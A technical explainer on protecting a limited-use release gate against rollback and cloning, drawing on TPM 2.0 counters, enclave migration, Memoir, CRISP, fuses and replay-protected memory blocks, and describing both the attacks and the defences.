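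Another approach is to look for the copies directly. CloneBuster, a 2023 system for SGX, uses traces in the processor's cache to detect other running copies of the same enclave, according to *Reinforcing Secure Live Migration through Verifiable State Management* (Vasileaidis, Schunter and colleagues, 2025). Copies on different machines do not share a cache, so this method cannot find them. It also detects only copies that run at the same time, so detecting a single enclave that restarts from old state requires a counter as well.

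### Carrying the count to another machine

Migrating an enclave raises both problems at once. For a short time, its state exists on two machines, and a hardware counter on the old machine cannot move to the new one. Vasileaidis and colleagues designed a system called TALOS to deal with both. It moves single protected programs rather than whole virtual machines, and it works in four phases:

1. A trusted orchestrator certifies the migration service on each machine. It also supplies a record of the system calls that the program should make while it reloads its state.
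2. The target machine requests the program. The source checks the target's certificate, suspends the program, and sends its state in encrypted form, including keys and counter values.
3. The target loads the state, starts the program, and returns evidence that the right program has resumed. This evidence includes a random number chosen by the source, so an attacker cannot reuse evidence from an earlier migration.
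4. The source checks the evidence, shuts down the original and marks it as moved.

TALOS transfers the counter's value as an offset. If the gate moves after nine releases, the offset is 9 and the new machine's counter starts at 0. The gate adds the two, so its next release raises the local counter to 1 and the effective count to 10. If the counter values do not load correctly, the migration stops.

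To prevent clones, each migration service keeps a registry of running programs and blocks a second program with the same code fingerprint from starting. The registry also needs rollback protection. If the host could restart the service with an older registry, the service might allow a program that had already moved to another machine to start again.

The last phase can also fail if the message carrying the target's evidence is lost, because the source then cannot determine whether the program is running on the target. Restarting the original could create two gates, while leaving it suspended could mean that no gate is running.

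Vasileaidis and colleagues built prototypes on Intel SGX and on Keystone, an open-source TEE for RISC-V processors. They report that a complete migration on SGX takes about 550 milliseconds, although their times for the individual phases add up to about 807. Their experiments measured speed and did not include attacks. They argue for the system's security through a series of games, each defining what an attacker would have to achieve. The cloning game covers only attackers who try to run the program on a machine the orchestrator has not approved, so preventing a second copy on an approved machine depends on the registry.

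## What does a TPM counter promise?

The gate compares a TPM counter with the value signed into its records to detect old ones. The TPM guarantees only that the counter never goes down. Whether this protects the gate depends on who may raise or delete the counter and on how the gate reads it.

### Raising, deleting and re-creating a counter

The Trusted Computing Group, an industry body, publishes the TPM standard. Its *TPM 2.0 Library* page lists version 185, from March 2026, as the latest, but certified chips may follow older wording. The group's *Protection Profile PC Client Specific TPM* (2025), which sets certification requirements, refers to versions 1.59 and 1.83. The group's *Trusted Platform Module 2.0 Library Part 3* (2025) gives the rules for counters in version 184.

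A TPM keeps user-defined data in areas of permanent memory called non-volatile (NV) indexes. A counter index holds a 64-bit number that only the `TPM2_NV_Increment` command can change, by adding one. An attacker can't overflow the number back to zero, since at a thousand increments a second this would take about 585 million years.

A new counter has no value and can't be read until its first increment, which gives it a starting value that depends on the TPM's history. According to Arthur, Challener and Goldman, in *NV Indexes*, the TPM starts from the largest value that any counter on it has ever had, including deleted ones. Version 184 requires only that the starting value be greater than any value of an earlier counter with the same Name. The Name is a hash of the counter's public description, which consists of its handle (the number that commands use to refer to it), attributes, access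 policy and size. The reference code goes beyond Version 184's minimum by tracking the largest count of any deleted counter.

Suppose the gate's counter stands at 10 and an attacker deletes it. If they re-create it with the same description, its first value will be at least 11, so they cannot bring it back to 3. If they change the description, for example by substituting their own access policy, the Name changes too. A TPM that implements only the minimum could then start the new counter at 1, and the attacker could raise it to 3 to match the old records. A gate that identifies its counter only by the handle would accept this, so the gate must also check the Name.

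### Who can raise or delete it

Whoever creates the counter chooses who may raise it. The options are the platform (in practice the machine's firmware), the TPM's owner, anyone who knows the counter's password, and anyone who satisfies a policy. A policy is a set of conditions that the TPM checks, such as a signature from a particular key or a measurement showing that particular software is running. The creator can allow several of these options and can set different rules for reading the counter. The command-line tool *tpm2_nvincrement*, part of tpm2-tools, uses the counter's password by default.

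Anyone with permission to raise the counter can also halt the gate. If the gate's latest records contain 10 and somebody raises the counter to 11, no copy of the records matches the counter and the gate halts. The attacker gains no releases, but no command can lower the counter to undo this. If the creator made the counter lockable, anyone with permission to raise it can also block further increments, either until the next restart or permanently.

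A policy that lets only the measured gate software raise the counter prevents most of this, but the TPM's owner can still delete any counter created with the owner's authorisation. The Trusted Computing Group's *Trusted Platform Module Library Part 1* (2019) notes that an index, which is where the TPM stores a counter, becomes impossible to delete if its deletion requires a policy that nobody can satisfy. Only the platform's firmware can set this up, so an operator who installs the gate on an ordinary server usually has to accept that the owner can delete its counter.

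### Clearing the TPM

The `TPM2_Clear` command prepares a machine for a new owner. It removes every index that the previous owner created but keeps those that the platform created. It also replaces the secret from which the TPM derives the owner's storage keys, so data sealed under the old keys can no longer be opened.

Clearing the TPM therefore deletes the gate's counter but does not roll it back. The rule on starting values applies for the lifetime of the TPM, so a new counter with the old Name must start above the old value. After a clear, the gate finds no counter, cannot open anything sealed under the old keys, and halts.

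The gate's own set-up routine can undo this protection. Suppose the gate treats a missing counter as a first start, creates a new counter and writes new records with a count of zero. An attacker could then get ten more releases by clearing the TPM and deleting the files. Creating the counter should be a separate step that needs somebody's approval, and a gate that cannot find its counter should stop.

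### Counters kept partly in volatile memory

Permanent memory wears out with repeated writes, so a TPM may reject writes that come too often. For frequent use, the standard offers a hybrid counter, called "orderly". The TPM keeps the current value in volatile memory and copies it to permanent memory only occasionally, including at an orderly shutdown.

After a sudden loss of power, the TPM no longer has the exact value, so it restarts from the highest value the counter could have had. Suppose the TPM updates the permanent copy every 256 increments, and the power fails when the permanent copy holds 768 and the true value is 771. At the next start, the TPM sets the lowest eight bits of 768 to one, which gives 1,023. This is 252 higher than the true value, so the counter has not gone backwards.

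The gate cannot require its records to match such a counter exactly. Its latest records contain 771, so it would halt after every power cut. If it accepted records up to 255 steps behind the counter, all ten of its uses would fall within that range, and an attacker could restore the records from use 3. A hybrid counter works better for a program that only needs numbers it has never used before and can tolerate gaps in the sequence, such as the message-signing program that Parno and colleagues built.

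### Reading the right counter on the right TPM

The gate's commands to the TPM pass through the operating system and, in a virtual machine, often through the host's software. Either could answer in the TPM's place. An attacker could restore the records from use 3, intercept the gate's request to read the counter, and return 3 when the real counter contains 10. That matches the restored records, so the gate would make seven more releases. Someone who attaches a device to the wires between the TPM and the processor can do the same.

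The attacker could also move the gate's disk to another machine with a new TPM, create a counter there and raise it to 3. This works unless the gate needs a key sealed to the first TPM or checks which TPM it is using.

An authenticated session lets the gate check both the TPM and the counter:

1. During set-up, the operator checks the TPM maker's certificate and records the public half of a key whose private half never leaves this TPM. The operator also records the counter's Name. The gate needs both values in a form that an attacker cannot alter.
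2. To start a session, the gate encrypts a random secret with the public key and sends it to the TPM. No other device can decrypt the secret. The gate and the TPM each derive a session key from it.
3. The gate adds a MAC, computed with the session key, to its read command. The MAC covers the counter's Name, so the TPM rejects the command if a different counter now has the same handle.
4. The TPM returns the value with a MAC of its own, which also covers fresh random numbers from both sides. An attacker cannot compute this MAC or reuse one from an earlier reply.

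A session may look protected, but it isn't if the gate supplies no secret and the counter has no password, because the MAC key is then empty. The Trusted Computing Group makes the MAC optional in that case. It also advises programs not to calculate a counter's Name from the description that the TPM returns on request. An attacker who intercepts that request could supply another counter's description, and the gate would then authenticate the wrong counter. The gate should use the Name recorded during set-up.

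A host that can read the gate's memory can steal the session key, so on a rented machine this method helps only if the gate runs in a TEE. Even then, the host can discard the messages and halt the gate.

An outside auditor can use a certified read instead. The auditor sends a new random number, and the TPM signs it together with the counter's Name and value. Because the number is new, the host cannot replay an old statement. To check the signature, the auditor needs evidence that the signing key belongs to the right TPM, usually a certificate from the TPM's maker. The Trusted Computing Group's *New computing specification implements PQC measures to protect users from quantum attacks* (2026) announces that version 185 supports signing such statements with keys that should withstand quantum computers.

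Two copies of the gate that share one counter can both read 9, whichever kind of read they use. Each copy should therefore increment the counter first, then read it, and make the release only if the value is exactly 10. The increment command returns no value, so the read has to be a separate command. If both copies increment the counter, the second to do so reads at least 11, so at most one copy makes the tenth release. If both increments happen before either read, both copies read 11 and neither makes the release.

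### What the number leaves open

A TPM counter lets the gate detect old records but not new false ones, because a correct counter value does not show who wrote a record. Suppose the counter contains 10 and an attacker has stolen the gate's signing key. The attacker writes new records that list no uses and no revoked approvals, includes the number 10, and signs them. The gate accepts them because the signature and counter value are correct.

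The counter also stores none of the gate's state, so it cannot replace records that someone has deleted or that never reached the disk before a crash.

TPM 2.0 has other index types that can hold a little more. Arthur and colleagues describe two that suit the gate's other records, and the table compares them with the counter.

| Index type | Permitted change | After deletion and re-creation | Possible use in the gate |
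|---|---|---|---|
| Counter | Add one | Starts above its old value | Detecting old records |
| Bit field | Set any of 64 bits, but never clear one | All bits are clear | Revoking up to 64 approvals |
| Extend | Replace the value with a hash of the old value and new data | Starts from zero | Storing the log head |

Arthur and colleagues use a certificate authority to show how an extend index works. Each time the authority signs a certificate, it adds an entry to a log on disk and feeds the entry's hash into the index. If an attacker restores a shorter log, the hash chain recalculated from it no longer matches the index.

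Bit fields and extend indexes lose their contents when someone deletes and re-creates them, so they need another defence. Arthur and colleagues consider a key that works only while bit 0 of a bit field is clear. The key's policy includes the bit field's Name, and only an administrator with a particular signing key can write to the bit field. Once bit 0 is set, an attacker cannot clear it, so they delete the bit field and create an identical one. The TPM does not accept the new one in the key's policy because nobody has written to it yet, and the attacker cannot write to it without the administrator's signature. If they create one with a write policy they can satisfy, its Name is different and the key's policy fails.

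This defence fails if the administrator does not notice the replacement and later revokes another user by setting, say, bit 5. The new bit field then counts as written and has the expected Name, but bit 0 is clear, so the first user's access returns. The administrator can avoid this by setting the bits of all revoked users with each revocation, which has no effect on bits already set.

### A key that works for ten uses

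The gate can also keep the limit of ten in the TPM instead of in its own records. The TPM seals the key that decrypts the protected item and releases that key to the gate only while the counter is below a limit. The counter may not start near zero, so the operator has to raise it once to get its first value before setting the limit. If that value is 743, the limit is 753.

For each release, the gate then does the following:

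1. It asks the TPM to check that the counter with the recorded Name is below 753, using the command `TPM2_PolicyNV`.
2. If the check succeeds, it obtains the key.
3. It raises the counter and confirms the new value.
4. It decrypts the item, releases it and erases the key from memory.

After ten releases the counter contains 753 and the TPM no longer releases the key, even if an attacker restores the whole disk. Arthur and colleagues suggest a similar policy for revoking a key. The key works while the counter equals the value it had when the policy was created, and incrementing the counter revokes it. Their list of commands compares the counter with zero, but a TPM 2.0 counter can't be used in a policy until someone has incremented it, and by then it is no longer zero.

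The check in step 1 does not raise the counter. If the gate skips step 3, the counter stays at 743 and the key remains available indefinitely. The same happens if any other program can satisfy the policy and obtain the key. The operator can add a condition to the policy so that only the measured gate software gets the key, but the limit still depends on that software raising the counter before every release.

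The TPM compares the counter with the limit only when it receives `TPM2_PolicyNV`, not when the program uses the key. So a program could open several sessions while the counter is at 752, pass the check in each, and obtain the key once per session after the counter has reached 753.

The TPM also cannot control copies of the key once it has released it. A faulty gate could keep the key after first receiving it and never contact the TPM again. The operator can avoid this by using a key that stays inside the TPM, for example to sign each release, provided that recipients refuse unsigned releases. The gate must then return to the TPM for every signature, but it still has to raise the counter itself.

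### Letting the TPM count the uses

*Virtual Monotonic Counters and Count-Limited Objects using a TPM* (Sarmenta, van Dijk and colleagues, 2006) proposed making the increment part of using the key. A count-limited object is an encrypted key or piece of data that a TPM will use only while an associated counter is within a given range. For a key with *n* uses, the TPM raises the counter each time it uses the key, so software cannot skip the increment. With a signing key limited to ten uses, even a compromised gate could obtain only ten signatures.

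Sarmenta and colleagues also describe objects that share a counter. If a hundred encrypted files share a counter with a limit of ten, a user can open files at most ten times in total. Another variant limits how many usable copies of an object exist but lets the object move between TPMs. This would allow the gate to move to another machine without creating a second gate. These objects needed new TPM functions, and the TPMs of the time did not limit how often they used an encrypted key.

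TPM 2.0 has a narrower feature, the PIN Pass index, which stores a count and a limit. A key's policy can require the index's password, and the TPM adds one to the count each time it accepts the password for this purpose. When the count reaches the limit, the TPM stops accepting the password. For some other passwords, the TPM can issue a ticket that lets a program reuse the approval later. According to the Trusted Computing Group, it issues only an empty ticket for a PIN Pass index, so a program cannot reuse a counted approval.

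Unlike a counter, a PIN Pass index allows ordinary writes, so anyone with write access can lower the count or raise the limit. Version 184 forbids using the index's password to authorize writes, since users who know it could then extend their own limit. For the gate, only the people who approve releases should have write access, for example through a policy that requires their signature. A TPM owner or gate administrator with write access could reset the limit.

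### Many counters from one

A server that issues thousands of limited-use keys needs a counter for each. Sarmenta and colleagues report that TPM 1.2, the earlier standard, required a chip to store only four counters, and that after a program raised one, nobody could raise the others until the machine restarted. The standard's designers expected a trusted operating system to maintain any number of virtual counters and protect them with the one usable hardware counter. Sarmenta and colleagues proposed two schemes for virtual counters that do not depend on trusted software.

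The first works with TPM 1.2 and uses a signed log. Every increment of a virtual counter also increments the hardware counter, and the TPM signs a record of which virtual counter caused it. A virtual counter's value is the hardware counter's value at that virtual counter's latest increment. If counter A causes increment 101 and counter B causes 102 and 103, A's value is 101 and B's is 103. To prove that A is still at 101, the server must show the signed records for 102 and 103, which belong to B. It cannot hide a later increment of A because its record would be missing from the sequence.

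Reading counter A takes longer the more often other counters have gone up since A's last increment, and this delay has no upper limit. The values also jump unpredictably. If A is the next counter to go up, its value changes from 101 to 104. These values are enough to detect an old record, but they do not count uses, so the scheme cannot enforce a limit of ten.

The second scheme uses a Merkle tree with one virtual counter at each leaf. The tree stays on the untrusted disk while the TPM protects the root. To raise a counter, the server gives the TPM the counter's current value and the hashes along its path. With a million counters, a path has about 20 levels. The TPM checks the value and hashes against the root, adds one to the counter and calculates the new root. Each increment raises a counter by exactly one. The TPM has to perform the update itself, which TPM 1.2 could not do.

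TPM 2.0 removes the limit of one usable counter per restart and lets users create as many counters as the TPM's resources allow. A trusted gate can keep the use counts for all its approvals in its signed records and protect those records with a single hardware counter. Sarmenta and colleagues' tree would still be useful where the software that keeps the counts might misreport them.

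## How is a counter tied to stored state without losing it in a crash?

The counter and the disk are separate devices, so the gate has to update one before the other, and the power can fail between the two updates.

Let *C* be the value in the hardware counter and *K* a secret key that only the gate can use. After each change, the gate stores a record

*R*ₖ = (*S*ₖ, *k*, MAC(*K*, *S*ₖ ‖ *k*)),

where *S*ₖ is the gate's state: the use count, the revocation list and the log head. At start-up, the gate accepts a record only if its MAC is correct and *k* = *C*. To move to the next state, it has to store *R*ₖ₊₁ and raise *C* to *k* + 1.

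### Which write comes first

Suppose *C* is 9, the latest record is *R*₉, which lists nine uses, and somebody presents a valid approval for the tenth.

If the gate raises the counter first and the power then fails, *C* is 10 but the disk still holds *R*₉. This mismatch causes the permanent halt described earlier, and an attacker who controls the power can cause it deliberately.

Accepting a record that is one step behind the counter, to allow for a crash, removes the limit on releases. An attacker can obtain a release, restore the previous record, and send a request that the gate will refuse. The gate logs the refusal in a new record with the old use count and an up-to-date number. The attacker can then repeat this indefinitely.

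If the gate stores the record first, it writes *R*₁₀ next to *R*₉ and then raises the counter. If the power fails between these two steps, *C* is still 9, so the gate restarts from *R*₉ and ignores *R*₁₀. The gate must keep *R*₉ until the counter has gone up, because otherwise its only record would be one step ahead of the counter and it would be stuck again.

In this order, *R*₉ stays valid until the counter moves. If the gate releases the item as soon as it has stored *R*₁₀, an attacker can take the item, cut the power before the increment, and request it again from *R*₉. The gate must therefore withhold every result until the counter has confirmed the increment. Results include error messages and any delay from which an attacker can guess the answer. If the power fails after the increment but before the release, the use is counted but the requester receives nothing. The gate can avoid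 this loss by recording the pending release in *R*₁₀ and completing it after the restart.

Holding back the result is necessary, but a patient attacker can still get around a plain counter:

1. With *C* at 9, the attacker sends a request that the gate will refuse. The gate stores a record numbered 10 that lists nine uses. The attacker copies it and cuts the power before the increment.
2. The gate restarts from *R*₉. The attacker requests the tenth release. The gate stores a different record numbered 10, which lists ten uses, raises the counter to 10 and releases the item.
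3. The attacker stops the gate and restores the copy from step 1. Its MAC is valid and its number matches the counter, so the gate accepts it and has one use left.

The gate followed the rule throughout, but the counter cannot be used to tell apart two records with the same number. Strackx and Piessens' second requirement, that a program must stick to an input it has accepted, rules out this case.

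### Memoir stores a history instead of a number

Memoir, the 2011 design by Parno and colleagues, prevents this by keeping a summary of all past requests in the TPM's protected memory. The summary is a hash chain like the gate's log head, but built from requests. Memoir computes each new summary *h*ₙ by hashing the request *r*ₙ together with the previous summary *h*ₙ₋₁.

The two records numbered 10 would have different summaries because they followed different requests, and the TPM would hold only one of those summaries. The summary is 20 bytes however long the history is.

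Every saved copy of the program's state, called a snapshot, carries the summary that was current when the program made it. If the gate ran on Memoir, it would handle a request as follows:

1. Untrusted software outside the gate writes the request to disk, next to the latest snapshot, and waits for the disk to confirm it.
2. The gate reads *h*ₙ₋₁ from the TPM and checks that the snapshot has the same summary and a valid MAC.
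3. The gate replaces the value in the TPM with *h*ₙ.
4. The gate carries out the request and hands over the response and a new snapshot tagged with *h*ₙ.
5. The outside software saves the snapshot and passes on the response.

If the power fails after step 3, the TPM holds *h*ₙ and the disk holds the snapshot from before the request. A plain counter would leave the gate stuck here. With Memoir, the outside software presents the old snapshot and the saved request. The gate hashes them together, confirms that the result matches the value in the TPM, and carries out the request again. If an attacker substitutes a different request, the hash doesn't match and the gate rejects it.

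Running a request twice is safe only if the program does the same thing both times, so Memoir requires deterministic programs. The time of day has to be part of the request, signed by a trusted clock if necessary. Random numbers come from a generator whose secret starting value is part of the encrypted state, so a repeated request gets the same numbers. Memoir does not support multithreaded programs.

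Parno and colleagues argue that repeating a request reveals nothing beyond what the first run revealed. For the gate, this holds if the request names the recipient, since the second run then sends the same item to the same person. If a release also triggered something outside the gate, such as a payment, the payment system would have to recognise the repeated request and ignore it.

The TPM must be updated before the gate carries out the request, because even the running time can reveal the result. Suppose a password program takes longer to reject a wrong guess than to accept a right one. An attacker could submit a guess, wait slightly longer than a correct one would take, and cut the power if no answer had arrived. If the program had not yet updated the TPM, the attacker could restart it from the old snapshot, and the wrong guess would not be counted.

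Parno and colleagues rejected another design for the same reason. In that design, the program encrypts its new state and its answer and hands both to the outside software. It decrypts the answer only after that software has saved both and the program has updated the TPM. An attacker could infer the answer from the size of the encrypted data and the time it took to produce, then decide whether to let the update go ahead.

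Memoir cannot recover without the latest snapshot or the saved request, so Parno and colleagues allow only the system's administrator to change these files. A hostile administrator can stop the program permanently but cannot roll it back.

### Fewer slow writes, at the price of a backup battery

Memoir's first version writes to the TPM's permanent memory on every request, which is slow and wears out the chip. Parno and colleagues designed a second version that mostly uses a Platform Configuration Register (PCR), a volatile TPM register. A PCR returns to zero when the machine restarts. Until then, software can change it only by having the TPM replace its value with a hash of the old value and some new data.

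This version splits the summary into two parts, *N* in permanent memory and *P* in the PCR. A request *r* changes only the second part:

*P*ₙₑw = H(*P* ‖ H(*s* ‖ *r*)),

where *s* is a secret that only the protected program knows. Before the machine shuts down, a checkpoint routine folds both parts into permanent memory by replacing *N* with H(*N* ‖ *P*). The restart then clears *P*.

An attacker could cut the power before the checkpoint. *P* would return to zero while *N* kept its value from the last start, so the snapshot from that start would look current. To prevent this, the program sets a guard bit in permanent memory at the first request after each start, and the checkpoint clears it. If the guard bit is set and *P* is zero, the program will not run. The attacker also can't rebuild an earlier value of *P* by feeding the same requests into the PCR again, because that requires *s*.

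As a result, any power failure that skips the checkpoint stops the program permanently. This version therefore needs an uninterruptible power supply, a battery that keeps the machine running long enough to save the summary. It survives an operating system crash only if the hardware starts the checkpoint routine by itself. Parno and colleagues proposed doing this with a processor mode that runs beneath the operating system, but did not build that part.

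*Pasture* (Kotla, Rodeheffer and colleagues, 2012) adapted the idea for people who take encrypted data offline and must later prove which items they never opened. It assumes that an attacker can tap the connections between the processor and its memory, which would expose Memoir's secret *s*, so it uses a second PCR instead. After each restart, a trusted recovery routine checks that the first PCR holds the latest summary and then puts a special value in the second. The TPM decrypts an item only if both PCRs hold the right values. Pasture also stops permanently if the machine loses power before a checkpoint.

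### What the proofs cover and what the protection costs

Parno and colleagues proved both versions of Memoir safe in TLA+, a language for describing systems mathematically, and had a computer check every step. They first wrote a short ideal description in which each request starts from the state that the previous one produced. They then described the first version in detail, including actions that restart the machine or fill its memory with almost anything an attacker might choose. The proof shows that every possible sequence of these actions matches a permitted sequence in the ideal description. A second proof shows that the version that uses the PCR matches the first version in the same way.

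The proofs have 5,816 steps and, with the specifications, fill a 390-page report. They show that the design never runs on stale state, but not that it always recovers from a crash. They cover only the protocol, not the C code that implements it.

Parno and colleagues measured the overhead by running a program that only carried 1 KB of state. They ran it 1,000 times in each configuration on a desktop computer with an Infineon TPM. The totals below are sums of the differences they report.

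| Protection | Mean time per request |
|---|---|
| None beyond isolation from other software | about 50 ms |
| Encryption and integrity | about 57 ms |
| Memoir, writing to permanent memory each time | about 133 ms |
| Memoir, using the PCR | about 116 ms |

Rollback protection accounts for 76 ms of the third figure, with 43 ms spent saving the request to disk and 33 ms writing to the TPM. The PCR version is only 17 ms faster, because reading and changing the register also takes time. Its main benefit is that it writes to permanent memory only twice per start.

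### How one changed bit can be enough

Ariadne, by Strackx and Piessens, changes one bit of permanent memory per update, which is the theoretical minimum. If no bit changed, the protected memory would look the same before and after the update, and the gate could not distinguish the old record from the new one.

One bit is enough if every update produces a value that the memory has not held before. Ordinary binary counting doesn't achieve this with single-bit changes. Going from 3 to 4 means going from 011 to 100, which changes all three bits, and a power failure halfway through could leave a value such as 111. A Gray code puts the same values in a different order, in which neighbours always differ by one bit:

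000, 001, 011, 010, 110, 111, 101, 100.

The fourth and fifth values, which stand for 3 and 4, are 010 and 110, so they differ in only one bit. If the power fails during the change and the memory can write a single bit cleanly, the counter holds either the old value or the new one. The counter still needs many bits, because a one-bit counter would return to its earlier value every two updates and old records would become valid again.

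A Gray code can also reduce wear. In ordinary binary, the lowest bit changes at every update. Some Gray codes spread the changes almost evenly, so a 20-bit counter could run through all 1,048,576 values while each bit changed only about 52,000 times. This helps only if the memory can rewrite single bits, and a program cannot choose how a finished TPM stores its counter. Strackx and Piessens had cheap devices in mind, where permanent memory may wear out quickly and every extra part adds to the price. They also say Ariadne can run on processors with Intel's SGX.

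Like the plain counter, a counter that differs only in changing fewer bits could still leave the gate stuck after a crash or let it accept a second record with the same number.

### How fast, and for how long

If the gate increments the counter once per change and each increment takes *t* seconds, the gate can make at most 1/*t* changes per second. Kotla and colleagues state that updating a TPM's permanent memory or counter can take as long as 500 ms, which would limit the gate to two changes per second. Parno and colleagues measured faster increments, between 30 and 68 ms on three TPMs from different makers, which would allow 15 to 33 changes per second.

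Some chips also limit how often they accept an increment. The older TPM 1.2 standard required a chip to support only one every five seconds. Parno and colleagues tested three chips that followed this standard. The Infineon chip accepted one increment every 3.55 seconds, so it could protect only about 17 changes a minute. The Atmel chip accepted one every 4.12 seconds, and the STMicro chip had no apparent limit. These results are a poor guide to the speed of a current TPM, which an operator would have to measure.

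Wear sets a second limit, because a memory that survives *W* writes lasts *W*/*f* seconds at *f* writes per second. Parno and colleagues give about 100,000 writes as the expected life of a TPM's permanent memory. *CRISP* (Hartono, Brito and Fetzer, 2024) lists 300,000 to 1.4 million writes for a TPM counter, and its table also includes a less durable memory that survives 10,000.

| Writes before failure | One write a second | One write a minute | 100 writes a day |
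|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 2.8 hours | 7 days | 100 days |
| 100,000 | 28 hours | 69 days | 2.7 years |
| 1.4 million | 16 days | 2.7 years | 38 years |

A TPM lasts much longer when a design writes to it only around a restart. Kotla and colleagues' design needs two writes to permanent memory and one counter increment per restart. They calculate that a TPM would last more than 130 years at one restart a day and about five years at one restart an hour.

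The release gate makes only ten releases, and even with several revocations a day it would take years to wear out a TPM. But if the gate logs every refused request and raises the counter each time, an attacker who sends two bad requests a second could use up 100,000 writes in about 14 hours. The gate should limit how often strangers can trigger an increment, or let many refusals share one.

### Batching and the window it opens

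Batching shares one increment among several changes. If *b* changes share an increment that takes *t* seconds, the gate can make *b*/*t* changes per second, and the counter wears *b* times more slowly. With 100 changes per increment, even a 500 ms counter could protect 200 changes a second. Kotla and colleagues used batching to share other slow TPM operations among many updates. Signing or decrypting took their TPMs almost half a second regardless of batch size, so with 460 updates per batch they reached about 1,000 updates a second.

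The gate can hold back every result in the batch until the counter has gone up, which is as safe as one increment per change but makes each requester wait. Or it can answer immediately and raise the counter afterwards, but an attacker can undo the whole batch until the counter goes up.

CRISP, which protects the files of unmodified programs in SGX enclaves, takes the second approach by default. When a program forces a write to disk, CRISP reports success immediately and queues the write. A separate thread regularly collects the queued writes, computes one hash over the resulting files, stores the hash with the next counter number, and raises the counter.

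A write that arrives just after an increment has begun has to wait for that increment and then for its own. Hartono and colleagues therefore put the longest window at twice the counter's write time, or 40 ms for the 20 ms counter they assumed. In their test with a program that wrote constantly, a batch contained 206 forced writes on average and took 63 ms to protect. They simulated the counter using published speeds, so a real device might behave differently.

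Forty milliseconds is long enough to attack the gate. Suppose the count is 3 and the attacker sends seven valid requests at once. The gate stores the new counts, treats them as safe, and releases seven items. The attacker cuts the power before the increment and restores the files from use 3, which still match the counter. If the host can delay the counter's replies, it can lengthen the window. CRISP limits the delay by stopping the program when a write has waited longer than a set time.

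Programs can avoid the window with a call that waits for the counter. CRISP records the counter value assigned to the latest stored files, and the call returns only when the counter has reached that value. If the gate makes this call before each release, an attacker who restores older files gains no more than they would from an ordinary crash, because the gate has not yet made the release.

The slowdown depends on how often a program waits and whether it has other work to do in the meantime. In the single-threaded constant-writing test, waiting after just 1% of writes cut the speed to 31% of the speed without waiting, and the average batch shrank to 47 writes and 34 ms. In a web service with 32 threads, waiting in 1% of requests increased the average response time by 4%, and waiting in 20% increased it by 65%. Hartono and colleagues also ran a standard database benchmark on MariaDB, which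 reached 83% of its normal speed. In that test, CRISP raised the counter at most once every 100 ms to reduce wear, which also leaves writes unprotected for longer.

CRISP does not solve the crash problem. If the program crashes after storing a new number but before incrementing the counter, the stored number is ahead and the program cannot restart. It also cannot restart if new data reach the disk but the matching hash does not. Hartono and colleagues say the operator must then start with a fresh environment, and they suggest logging intended writes as a future remedy. For the gate, starting fresh would be as dangerous as treating a missing counter as a first start, because an attacker who could crash the gate at the right moment might get ten more releases.

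The gate can still use batching for refused requests and routine log entries, since losing the last few of these gives nobody an extra release. It should wait for the counter before releasing an item or telling staff that a revocation has taken effect. Otherwise, an attacker could restore the list from a moment earlier while staff believed they had withdrawn an approval.

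## What other hardware can hold the latest version number?

A TPM counter protects the gate only if nobody can roll back the memory that holds the counter. Some TPMs have such memory on their own chip, while others depend on another component for it.

### Where a TPM keeps its state

A discrete TPM is a separate chip with its own permanent memory. A firmware TPM is a program that runs on a security core in the main processor. *Hello Again* (Werling, Prein and colleagues, 2026) reports that the firmware TPMs from AMD and Intel and the one in Microsoft's Pluton security processor have no permanent memory of their own. They encrypt their state and store it on the flash chip that also holds the machine's start-up firmware.

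Someone who connects a programming device to that flash chip can copy the TPM's encrypted state and write it back later, just as an attacker might do with the gate's files, although they can't read the state or change a counter in it. The processor therefore needs another reference point to check that the TPM's state is current, and the gate's counter is only as reliable as that reference point.

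Since October 2020, Microsoft's hardware rules for Windows have required a TPM that keeps its state in outside memory to protect that state against rollback if the platform has suitable hardware. The Windows 11 rules list AMD processors from the Zen 2 generation onwards, recent versions of Intel's TPM firmware, and Qualcomm machines with replay-protected storage. Manufacturers can use replay-protected storage or a counter inside the flash chip. Some Intel machines have neither and appear to use a timer-based counter in the chipset's management engine. Werling and colleagues found that some machines on the market don't meet the requirement.

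Windows 11 accepts either kind of TPM, so an operator has to check which kind a machine has. The kind may also change, because Microsoft announced in July 2026 that it was phasing out Pluton's TPM function on AMD and Qualcomm machines in favour of the processor maker's firmware TPM or a discrete one.

A discrete TPM avoids the problem with the flash chip, but it communicates with the processor over exposed wires. The gate needs the authenticated session described earlier to detect false replies on those wires.

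### Fuses and on-chip counters

A processor or microcontroller can also have a counter on its own chip. The simplest kind uses fuses, bits that the chip can set once and never clear. Trusted Firmware describes a counter that sets one more fuse at each increment, so a counter with the range of a 10-bit number needs 1,024 fuses.

If the gate raised the counter for ten releases and a hundred revocations, it would need 110 fuses. It would not have enough fuses to use one for every refused request. Arm's design rules for microcontrollers require a counter to stop at its maximum instead of returning to zero, so a gate with no fuses left could never record another change.

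The Trusted Firmware project prefers rewritable memory on the chip, such as embedded flash, which doesn't need a separate bit for each value. Under Arm's rules, a version counter must keep its value without power for the life of the device, and only trusted software may raise it. These counters protect against someone who can rewrite an external flash chip or memory card. This protection depends on the microcontroller and on the software that may raise the counter.

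An on-chip counter has the same crash problem as a TPM counter. Trusted Firmware's proposed design for secure storage deals with this by using three counters. Suppose counters A, B and C all contain 9 and the gate wants to save its tenth use:

1. It raises A to 10 and includes that number in the new record's authentication tag.
2. It writes the record to flash.
3. It raises B to 10, and then C.

At start-up, the gate accepts a record that matches A, or one that matches C if B and C are equal. If the power fails between steps 1 and 2, A contains 10 while B and C still contain 9, so the gate can resume from its old record. Once B has increased, the gate no longer accepts the old record. The gate should release the item only after all three counters agree.

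This design also prevents the attack in which two different records have the same number. If the gate abandons record 10 after a power cut, its next attempt raises A to 11. Once all three counters reach 11, record 10 matches none of them. However, on a chip that uses fuses for its counters, three counters need three times as many fuses as one.

### The protected block in phone storage

Many storage chips contain a small area called a replay-protected memory block (RPMB). *Keyless Entry* (2025) lists three kinds of storage that can have one: eMMC and UFS, common in phones and other small devices, and NVMe, common in computers.

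The storage chip and the processor share a secret key. According to Prado's *RPMB, a secret place inside the eMMC*, the processor starts a write by computing a MAC from the key, the new data and the current value of a write counter. The storage chip checks the MAC and the counter before it accepts the data, and each successful write raises the counter by one. If an attacker records the command for use 3 and sends it again later, the chip rejects it because the counter has increased. The counter has 32 bits, no command can reset it, and it stops at its maximum.

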